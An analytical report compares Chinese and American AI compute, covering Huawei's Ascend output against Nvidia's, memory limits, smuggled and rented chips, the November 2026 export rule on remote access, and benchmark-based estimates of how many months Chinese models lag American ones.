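The record supports the claim that analysts tend to underestimate how many chips Huawei can make, but it gives much less support to the claim that Huawei is catching up. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's compute output rose from 180,000 H100e in 2024 to 530,000 in 2025, and will rise by another two-thirds to 880,000 in 2026. Between 2025 and 2026, Nvidia's output more than doubles, from about 10 million to 23 million. Huawei's output therefore falls from a little over 5% of Nvidia's to just under 4%, even though Huawei makes nearly twice as many chips. This is partly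 because half of Huawei's 2026 chips are the slower 950PRs. McGuire calculates that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, it would produce less than half as much compute as Nvidia.

### Spare capacity for logic dies

Output held down by a memory shortage could rise quickly if the shortage ended. SemiAnalysis argues that SMIC can make far more logic dies than Huawei can use. It bases this on estimates of how many wafers, the discs of silicon on which factories print dies, SMIC can process. Patel and colleagues conservatively estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month with its 7-nanometre and better processes by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They calculated that at most 20,000 wafers a month would be enough to make millions of Ascend dies.

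This is easy to check. A standard wafer is 300 millimetres across and has room for about 80 dies as large as those in the 910C:

20,000 wafers × 12 months × 80 dies ≈ 19 million dies a year

SMIC's yields are poor, but if only 30% of those dies worked, that would still be nearly six million, enough for 2.9 million 910Cs. The Ascend 950's dies are smaller, so about 140 fit on a wafer. At the same yield, making all the 950s in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate would take about 4,200 wafers a month, or 7% of the capacity SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have.

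Huawei could also get more wafers for its Ascend chips by making fewer phone processors, which compete with them for space at SMIC. It is building its own factories too, and spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Patel and colleagues cite reports that these factories could together make more than SMIC by 2026.

They estimated that with enough HBM for all the available logic dies, Huawei could have made 1.175 million chips in 2025 instead of 805,000. They thought five million 910Cs were possible in 2026, which would equal about 3.9 million H100e. That would be more than four times Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's actual output, and 17% of Nvidia's output. Because HBM could make this much difference, its supply is worth watching more closely than the number of chips Huawei currently makes.

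The weak point is that SMIC's ability to make large dies in quantity was hard to verify in 2024 and 2025. A 910B has one logic die and a 910C has two, so the chips SemiAnalysis counted for those years needed about two million dies, fewer than Huawei had already obtained from TSMC. Huawei could have made them all without SMIC, and McGuire thought it possible that few or none of them contained SMIC dies. The 950 is a better test because Epoch AI expects it to depend much more on SMIC. Huawei was mass-producing the 950PR by early 2026, which suggests that SMIC can supply at least these smaller dies in large numbers.

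### The other Chinese chip designers

Comparing Huawei with Nvidia leaves out about half of the AI chips that Chinese companies sell. The largest of the other designers is T-Head, which belongs to the e-commerce company Alibaba. Kunlunxin belongs to the search company Baidu, and Cambricon and Hygon specialise in chips. IDC's counts cover all of them. AMD's figure comes from the Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*.

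| Company | Chips shipped in China, 2025 | Share, 2025 | Share, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,200,000 | 55% | 34% |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 20% | 28% |
| T-Head | 265,000 | 7% | 7% |
| AMD | 160,000 | 4% | – |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 3% | 5% |
| Kunlunxin | 116,000 | 3% | 4% |
| Hygon | – | – | 3% |

Chinese companies shipped 1.65 million chips in 2025, so those other than Huawei shipped about 840,000. If these were on average as fast as Cambricon's Siyuan 590, at 0.26 H100e, they would add about 220,000 H100e to Huawei's 530,000, or about 40%. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for around 80% of Chinese AI compute production, in which case the others add only about 25%. Applied to 2026, these two percentages would raise Chinese output from 3.8% of Nvidia's to between 4.8% and 5.4%.

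The smaller companies are growing fast. IDC found that nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers it tracks shipped more chips in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Cambricon was aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Epoch AI cites. It shipped 5% of the first half's total of about two million chips, or roughly 100,000, so it would need to ship four times as many in the second half to reach its target. It was relying partly on a new chip, the Siyuan 690, that was not due in large numbers until then.

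But American output also includes chips from designers other than Nvidia. McGuire estimates that Google's AI chips alone had 34% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025. On these figures, counting every designer raises the Chinese total but does not narrow the gap with the US.

*China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reported in July that Chinese designers had more than half of their home market. But that share counts chips regardless of speed, and includes only chips sold in China. Huawei had 28% of the Chinese market by number of chips in the first half of 2026. Worldwide, it made 6% of the AI chips sold in the first quarter, or about 3% after adjusting for performance, according to Epoch AI figures quoted by The Wire China.

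Even within China, unit shares can't show whether Nvidia or Huawei supplied more compute. IDC did not say which products made up the 678,000 chips it attributed to Nvidia, or whether they included Blackwells, as 凤凰网 noted. By McGuire's figures, an H20 is about a sixth as fast as an H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as an H100. Nvidia's chips would therefore amount to about 110,000 H100e if they were all H20s, but 1.7 million if they were all Blackwell Ultras. Huawei's 572,000 chips were equivalent to between 290,000 and 450,000 H100e, depending on the mix of 950s and 910Cs. So Nvidia may have supplied anywhere from a quarter as much compute as Huawei to almost six times as much.

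Analysts disagree about the number of chips. The brokerage Bernstein estimated that Nvidia and Huawei each had about 40% of the Chinese market in 2025, and predicted 8% for Nvidia and 50% for Huawei in 2026, according to ABC News. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that its share is zero. They may be counting different things, since Nvidia's legal sales don't include all the Nvidia chips that reach Chinese buyers.

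A rising Chinese share also partly reflects Nvidia's exclusion from China, where its shipments fell by 44% in a year when its worldwide output was growing quickly. Meanwhile, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute at just over 5% at the end of 2025, and falling.

### Memory bandwidth and price

Because H100-equivalents leave out memory bandwidth, Epoch AI also compared the two companies by the total bandwidth of the chips they make. On this measure, Huawei's output using only Chinese HBM is 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028, compared with about 0.5% and 1% when measured by arithmetic performance.

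The gap is smaller in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic speed because bandwidth has improved more slowly throughout the industry, so being three or four years behind matters less. In 2026 Huawei gets slightly more bandwidth from each gigabyte of HBM than Nvidia does, but Epoch AI expects Nvidia to get 2.9 times as much as Huawei by 2028.

Most of Huawei's 2026 chips do not use Chinese HBM, so its total bandwidth is much larger than those percentages suggest. Multiplying the number of 950PRs, 910Cs and 950DTs by their bandwidths gives:

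750,000 × 1.6 + 430,000 × 3.2 + 320,000 × 4 ≈ 3.9 million terabytes per second

Huawei's chips together have as much bandwidth as 1.15 million H100s. Epoch AI's figures imply that Nvidia's total is equal to about 20 million H100s, so Huawei's share is between 5% and 6%, and the gap is about 18-fold instead of 25-fold. Bandwidth is probably the fairer measure for a company that mainly wants to run models for users, but it still doesn't support the claim that Huawei could supply the world.

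Huawei also gets more out of its scarce HBM by splitting work between two chips. It designed the 950PR to process prompts and saves HBM for the 950DT, which generates the answers. Epoch AI suggests that the 950PR is more like Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, which has the same FP4 speed and bandwidth, than a Blackwell Ultra. Comparing every Ascend with Nvidia's best chip is therefore a little unfair to Huawei. But Nvidia's customers can split work this way too, and Epoch AI would not be surprised if American laboratories already do.

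Huawei also looked competitive on price, at least until recently. At Epoch AI's assumed prices of $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a Blackwell Ultra, each chip offers 0.2 gigabytes per second of bandwidth per dollar. At the 950DT's September price of about $37,000, it offers 0.11, and the Blackwell Ultra offers nearly twice as much. A lower price would help Chinese buyers, but it wouldn't increase Huawei's output while memory limits how many chips the company can make.

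### Linked systems and software

Epoch AI considers Huawei most competitive in large systems. Developers train and run big models on many chips at once, and chips sit idle while waiting for data from each other. Fast links between chips can therefore partly make up for weaker individual chips.

| System | Chips | Total H100e | Data each chip can send (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell Ultra) | 72 | 180 | 0.9 |
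| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 300 | 0.4 |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 4,100 | 1.0 |

Huawei already ships the CloudMatrix 384, which has about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's rack but needs more than five times as many chips and takes up 16 racks. Like Nvidia's system, it lets all the chips communicate at full speed at the same time. Data leaving an Nvidia rack uses a separate network that is about nine times slower, so Huawei can keep a larger job within its fast network.

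Huawei cannot do the same with 8,192 chips. Epoch AI explains that the SuperPoD connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the full system. Data going from one end to the other passes through several shared links, any of which can become congested. The 1 terabyte per second figure is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, and the data may reach a distant chip more slowly. Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge the whole system's performance.

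This design suits many recent models, which consist of a large number of "experts", parts of the network of which only a few are active for any piece of text. Developers can spread the experts over many chips, so that each chip stores and computes less. The chips then exchange many very small messages, and how quickly a chip can send and receive them matters more than how much data each link can carry per second. For other work, programmers have to arrange the job so that most communication stays between neighbouring chips.

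Large systems do not change the comparison of output, because adding up H100-equivalents already assumes perfect links between Huawei's chips. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, McGuire says that the US government analyses he worked on in 2024 and 2025 assumed that linking chips together lost no performance, because the loss was difficult to model. Better networks can bring Huawei's real performance closer to this theoretical total, but not above it.

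Software also affects how much of a chip's theoretical speed developers can use. In one test that Epoch AI cites, the same Nvidia system generated nearly five times as much text per chip with one program for running models as with another. Huawei's programming tools, CANN, are less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, and this has caused problems in practice. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei engineers, and it went back to Nvidia chips.

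Huawei's software could improve faster than its hardware. Huawei has made many parts of its CANN software open-source, and it gave the Ascend 950 hardware support for the programming style CUDA is based on. Export controls push more Chinese developers to use Ascend chips, and they find faults that Huawei can fix. Epoch AI thinks this process could improve Huawei's real performance faster than its specifications suggest, but that it has only just begun. Chinese labs still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

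## From chips made to compute that Chinese developers can use

Chinese laboratories train on whatever good chips they can get, and many of those are American. So Huawei's output, just under 4% of Nvidia's in 2026, is a poor measure of the compute they can use.

National totals can also mislead, because a frontier training run needs many chips available to one laboratory. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China does not need as much compute as the United States, only enough in one place for a single laboratory to keep up. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, split roughly evenly between research and serving users.

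### Adding up the channels

The most detailed public estimate is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, in which analyst Aqib Zakaria adds up the compute from four channels as of around the end of 2025.

| Channel | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
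| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Chinese-made chips are less than a third of the total, and Huawei's are about a quarter. H20s make up nearly half of the legal imports, measured by arithmetic speed. China bought about 1.5 million of them, but each has only 15% of an H100's speed, so together they count as 224,000 H100e. That figure understates their value for running models, because the H20 has plenty of memory bandwidth.

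The first and third rows come mostly from company reports and are fairly reliable. For smuggling and rental, Zakaria used simulations that draw a random value for each unknown input, repeat this many times and take the median result. The accuracy of these estimates depends on the ranges Zakaria chose for the inputs. When prosecutors revealed one large smuggling case, Zakaria's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 H100e to 312,000.

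A companion article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, estimates how much compute China's AI developers need for their workloads and also arrives at 2.8 million H100e. The two analysts did not share their numbers until both had finished. But the second estimate involves even more guessing than the first, and its author acknowledges that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

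A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a Chinese government speech that puts the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOPS at the end of 2025. If that figure refers to FP16 performance, it equals 1.6 million H100e, not far from Zakaria's estimate of 1.8 million for chips inside China.

### Legal imports and a forecast for 2026

Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote an early estimate of chip smuggling for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gave a median forecast that China would acquire compute equal to 320,000 B300s in 2026, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. A B300, Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, counts as about 2.5 H100e, so his median is about 800,000 H100e and his interval about 375,000 to 1.5 million. The forecast excludes chips that are rented rather than acquired.

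| Channel | Share of forecast | Forecast (H100e) | Later evidence (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s | 60% | 480,000 | About 100,000 |
| Huawei chips made in China | 25% | 200,000 | Up to 880,000 |
| Smuggled chips, and Huawei chips made abroad through proxies | 15% | 120,000 | No count for 2026 |

An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so Grunewald was expecting about 480,000 H200s. Chinese buyers got far fewer. In July, the Commerce Department's Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Both governments had slowed the trade. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a worry in China that buying H200s would make the country dependent on a supply Washington could cut off.

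ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Tencent, which owns WeChat, received their first H200s in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's US licence covered up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China.

On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of the licensed chips to China in its latest quarter but was no longer shipping them (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent (The Express Tribune, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Nvidia also left China out of its next quarterly forecast of data-center revenue. That is weak evidence about future sales, because Nvidia did the same in August and then sold the $2.4 billion of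 chips (Stan, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*, 2026, for the August forecast).

Nvidia did not give the number of chips, but it is possible to estimate it from the price. In two of the smuggling cases listed in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), H100s cost about $25,000 each before the smugglers' markup. At that price:

$2.4 billion ÷ $25,000 ≈ 96,000 chips

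This is about a fifth of what Grunewald expected and about 3% of the three million H200s in the scenario McGuire considered for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR).

IDC counted far more Nvidia chips, 678,000 in the first half of 2026 according to TechNode, but its count covers the months before the first large H200 deliveries, so it does not support the forecast for licensed H200s. If these chips were all H20s, they would add only about 100,000 H100e. If they were all Blackwell Ultras, they would add more compute than the top of Epoch AI's range for all chips smuggled up to the end of 2025, so most of them were probably slower models.

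By contrast, Grunewald underestimated Huawei. He expected an HBM shortage to limit it to about 200,000 H100e, less than a quarter of Epoch AI's later estimate for the year. The 950PR, which probably needs no HBM, accounts for more than half of the difference.

The two errors partly cancel, so Grunewald's total looks more accurate than its parts. Huawei's 880,000 H100e and the licensed H200s add up to almost 1 million H100e, somewhat above his median. Smuggling at its 2025 rate would raise that to nearly 1.5 million, close to the top of his interval, and chips from Huawei's Chinese rivals could push it above that.

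Exports of Nvidia chips could have greatly narrowed the US lead in compute. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the United States would acquire 31 times as much AI compute as China in 2026 with no exports or smuggling, but less than four times as much if the US government allowed sales of the B30A, a smaller version of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra. The government has kept its ban on selling Blackwell chips to Chinese companies.

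### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI published the newest thorough estimate of smuggling in April 2026. It combined two methods to reach a median of 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute in China, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The first starts with chips that went missing outside China. Indictments and press investigations allege the diversion of about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for nine-tenths of this compute:

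- US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company that passed it on to China.
- Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only 86,000 at its sites.

Epoch AI reduces these figures because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling, which gives a median estimate of about 530,000 H100e.

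The second method uses sales inside China, where selling restricted chips is not illegal. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one handles in a year. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips. After allowing for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, this method gives about 700,000 H100e.

The two methods roughly agree, which is some reassurance, but both depend heavily on guesses. Epoch AI's central assumption in the first is that investigators have detected a quarter of all diversion. It based this figure partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and its range runs from 10% to 80%. The second method is even less precise, because it multiplies two very uncertain numbers. Zakaria's estimate of 452,000 H100e is lower mainly because it is based on a different mix of chips. Epoch AI thinks about half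 of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which are much faster than H100s.

Trade statistics offer a partial check on Epoch AI's median estimate. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. Malaysia alone could account for over a quarter of the median estimate, although the statistics don't show what was inside the servers.

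Nobody seems to have published a comparable total for 2026, but the trade has continued. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that develops the Kimi models, agreed in August to rent 32 servers with B300 chips in the western Chinese city of Qingyang, according to financing documents described in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026). The servers' owner, whose website describes it as a drone distributor, had bought them from a business that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with the owner.

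The rental price was about $2 million per server, roughly 350% above the US rate. If each server holds the usual eight chips, the deal covers about 640 H100e. Smuggled chips do reach Chinese laboratories, but they are an expensive way to build a large cluster.

### Chips rented abroad

Rental is the largest channel in ChinaTalk's estimate, and it is the least certain because American cloud companies do not publish how much compute they rent to Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a May 2026 post, could only place the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The upper figure is a limit, not a realistic estimate, because it assumes that Chinese companies could be renting a very large part of the compute that American laboratories don't use.

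Much of the known capacity is in Southeast Asia. Grunewald cites a SemiAnalysis finding that ByteDance is the largest customer of the American cloud company Oracle. He thought their biggest joint cluster, at a single site in Southeast Asia, might reach 250,000 B300-equivalents by the summer of 2026. That would be about 625,000 H100e, or 70% of Huawei's output for the year.

The delay in sending data between China and data centers abroad seems to be less of an obstacle to Chinese developers training large models on rented chips than Zakaria thought. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with each other inside the data center, and the developer only needs to send in the training data and collect the results. A reader of Zakaria's article objected on similar grounds and suggested that Chinese restrictions on exporting user data are the bigger obstacle.

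The US government believes that Moonshot, a leading Chinese laboratory, has probably trained models this way. Moonshot released Kimi K3, one of China's most capable models, on July 16, 2026. Six days later Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the company had acquired servers with GB300s, systems built around the Blackwell Ultra, and "has accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models". He said this broke US export rules. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment.

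Later accounts make the accusation sound firmer than Kratsios did. He wrote "likely", and his sentence about Thailand does not name K3, but in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, McGuire says the White House stated that Moonshot had trained K3 on banned chips in Thailand. Schwartz, a reporter at The Information, wrote that month that the Commerce Department's BIS was formally investigating whether companies like Moonshot were getting advanced American chips. If the allegation is true, Huawei's output has little bearing on how Moonshot trained its best model.

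### The rule of November 2026

Until November, the controls applied much more clearly to selling chips than to renting them out. BIS (2026) said in guidance on May 31 that chips for companies headquartered in China needed a licence even if the chips stayed in another country. But a Chinese company could still rent time on chips that someone else owned.

The new rule took effect on November 19 and covers rental directly. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone supplying advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies that are headquartered in China or have a Chinese parent. A licence is also required if a data center switches chips it already has to this use.

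"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, using whichever format gives the highest result. For the H100, the threshold works out as:

12,000,000 ÷ (1,979 × 8) ≈ 760 chips

The Blackwell Ultra scores highest in FP4, at 15,000 × 4 = 60,000, so 200 of them, which fill fewer than three of Nvidia's standard racks, are enough to reach the limit. Operators cannot easily avoid the rule by spreading work over several sites, because data centers that share computing resources are counted together. Any cluster large enough to train a frontier model is far above the limit.

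The rule also requires licences to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts many American companies. BIS considers these countries a higher risk for diversion (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*).

Chinese developers did not lose all rented compute at once. Data centers already serving Chinese customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. New deals are already affected. In the same week, Moonshot dropped a $150 million plan to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

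If Chinese companies lost all their rented chips, ChinaTalk's estimate would fall from 2.8 million H100e to 1.8 million. The actual loss depends on how many licences BIS grants and how well it can detect customers who hide their Chinese ownership.

### The American side of the comparison

Nvidia's output is a reasonable stand-in for the compute that the United States adds each year, because two differences between them nearly cancel. Nvidia sells chips worldwide, and IFP estimates that about 75% of the world's AI compute is in the United States. But American compute also includes Amazon's and Google's chips, and by McGuire's figures Google's alone add 34% to Nvidia's total. If three-quarters of Nvidia's chips and all of Google's went to American data centers, the total would be 109% of Nvidia's output.

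The ownership figures are similar. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Some of this compute is outside the United States, and Chinese companies rent part of it, so the same chips can count as American by owner and Chinese by user.

Counting chips without adjusting for speed makes China look much stronger. CSIS projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025, about three times China's 4.6 million. (Its breakdown gives China's total as 4.8 million in one place, but the components add up to 4.6 million.) CSIS warned that the gap in compute would be larger because American chips are faster.

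ChinaTalk's figures for each type of chip allow an estimate of how much larger. The table assumes that each group contains the same mix of models that ChinaTalk found.

| Chips in CSIS's count for China | Number | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A800 and H800 | 790,000 | 0.65 | 510,000 |
| Nvidia H20 and similar | 1,900,000 | 0.15 | 290,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 1,900,000 | 0.56 | 1,060,000 |
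| Total | 4,590,000 | 0.41 | 1,860,000 |

The main American cloud companies held about 16 million H100e at around the same date, according to Epoch AI's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. This raises the American lead from threefold to almost ninefold. Even that may understate the lead, because CSIS projected more chips of every type than ChinaTalk later counted. With ChinaTalk's numbers for the same chips, the lead would be about fifteenfold. Both figures exclude smuggled and rented chips.

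### China's share under each definition

Epoch AI puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute at just over 5%, but this seems to leave out smuggled chips. It estimates that smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's compute and a third of China's, which implies that China's full share was about 9%. ChinaTalk's total, including rented chips, is 14% of the 20 million H100e that Epoch AI counts worldwide.

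An older estimate that China has 15% of the world's AI compute is still cited. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) attributes it to Epoch AI, along with a share of about 70% for the United States. The 15% figure is now out of date because the world's stock of AI compute tripled during 2025, according to Epoch AI.

| Measure | Compared with | Date | China's share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
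| Huawei's output | Nvidia's output | 2026 | 3.8% | Epoch AI |
| Huawei's output, licensed H200s, and smuggling at between zero and its 2025 rate | Nvidia's output | 2026 | 4–6% | Calculated from Epoch AI and AsiaOne |
| Compute owned by Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | World stock | End of 2025 | Just over 5% | Epoch AI |
| The same, with smuggled chips | World stock | End of 2025 | About 9% | Calculated from Epoch AI |
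| Accessible compute, including rented chips | World stock | End of 2025 | 14% (9–24%) | Calculated from ChinaTalk |
| Number of chips | US chips | End of 2025 | 32% | CSIS |
| The same chips, weighted by speed | US cloud companies' compute | End of 2025 | 12% | Calculated from CSIS and ChinaTalk |

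## What comparisons of released models show

Chinese developers can use perhaps a tenth of the world's AI compute, but when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* described the American lead as "gone". A week later, British and American government testers reported that K3 was far behind the best American models at hacking.

Some analysts conclude from the public record that Chinese models nearly match American ones, while others see a steady lag of about half a year. Test results support both views, and the analysts differ mostly in which tests they rely on.

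### The evidence for near parity

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found a 2.7% difference between American and Chinese models, a sign of near parity. Bloomberg Intelligence tracks a similar percentage, which fell from 9% in May to 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The gap fell to about 3% after DeepSeek released its V4.1 Flash model in September, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The same article quotes Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, who puts China's lag at two to three months.

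Kimi K3 is the best single piece of evidence on this side. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) combines many tests into an Intelligence Index scored out of 100. In July, K3 scored 57, while models from two leading American laboratories scored 59 (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol) and 60 (Anthropic's Claude Fable 5). K3 cost about a third as much per task as Fable 5. On the site Arena, people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. K3 ranked first there for building web pages, and it ranked above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, for general text.

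Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, concluded that K3 had narrowed the gap to perhaps three to five months, from a much-debated six to nine. He argued for giving these public measurements a lot of weight, rather than assuming that American companies must be further ahead because they have more money.

### The evidence for a lag

In the spring, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models, found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026). But DeepSeek's own figures suggested that it was about as capable as American models only two months older.

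CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the best model from the Beijing company Z.ai level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before GLM-5.2. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both Chinese models only on hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for the models AISI tested in 2025.

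In *On Kimi K3*, AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also argued that K3 lags, by at least four months, with a best guess of six. Lambert's range of three to five months overlaps with his estimate, so the two disagree by much less than the headlines suggest.

### Turning scores into months

Estimating a gap in months takes two steps. The first is to combine each model's results on many benchmarks into one ability score. A plain average would be misleading, because some benchmarks are much harder than others and few models have been tested on all of them.

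CAISI and Epoch AI both use a method inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It treats models as students. In CAISI's version, each model has an ability θ and each question has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model answers correctly is:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the models' right and wrong answers. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty answers it correctly half the time. CAISI used 16 benchmarks and 35 models, and gave equal weight to five domains: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

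On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The odds ratio between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro is therefore:

10^((1,260 − 800) ÷ 400) ≈ 14

If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

The second step is to find the earlier American model with the same ability. For DeepSeek V4 Pro this was GPT-5, released in August 2025. CAISI also drew trend lines through each country's best models, and the American line was again about eight months ahead.

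Epoch AI's index also gives each benchmark a second number, which *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes as its slope. The slope measures how sharply scores rise with ability, and so how well the benchmark separates models of similar strength.

Models come out at irregular intervals and rarely score the same, so the second step involves some choice. scaling01, a pseudonymous blogger, calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 for K3 on Epoch AI's index. That placed K3 between GPT-5.3 Codex, released 5.3 months earlier, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released 4.4 months earlier. Using trend lines instead gave a lag of 6.1 months.

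The same calculation on the Artificial Analysis index gave a much shorter lag. K3 scored between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which were 1.6 and 1.2 months old, and the trend lines were 2.9 months apart. Both calculations use the same model and date, so the difference must come from the tests and how each index combines them.

These are all backward-looking gaps, which measure how long ago American models were as good as the Chinese model is now. A forward-looking gap measures how long Chinese developers will take to match today's best American model. scaling01's trend lines imply 11 months for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 for selected organisations only. Forward-looking gaps are forecasts, so they are less reliable, but they will be larger than backward-looking gaps whenever American models are improving faster than Chinese ones.

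### How precise the estimates are

Estimates of the gap in months are imprecise. In Epoch AI's table from May 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6. The first American model to reach that level was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, five months earlier. But K2.6's confidence interval, 148.4 to 159.3, includes the scores of both GPT-5, released more than eight months earlier, and GPT-5.5, released three days later. The order of the models is probably more certain than that interval suggests, because much of the uncertainty seems to affect all of them in the same way.

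The same gap in points can also correspond to different lengths of time. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were on average four months behind the best closed ones in early 2026, or eight points on its index. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also eight points apart, but they came out eight and a half months apart, so the gap looks about twice as long at OpenAI's pace.

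The four months can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's average lag of seven months for Chinese models either. The seven-month average covers releases from 2023 to the end of 2025 and includes closed Chinese models, while the four-month figure covers only the first months of 2026 and excludes closed models. Epoch AI had put the open-weight lag at about three months in October 2025, so its estimates don't show open models catching up over that winter.

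Even if the lag has shrunk in months, the gap in ability may have stayed about the same. Mowshowitz points out that UK AISI's figure for the lag fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months while progress was speeding up, so each month of lag came to represent more progress.

The table below lists the gaps for three Chinese models. The estimate for GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026).

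| Chinese model | Basis of the comparison | Closest American models | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own results | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | About 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, long network attack | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five domains | GPT-5 | About 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai's claim about coding | Between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 or less |
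| GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all domains | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, long network attack | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 |
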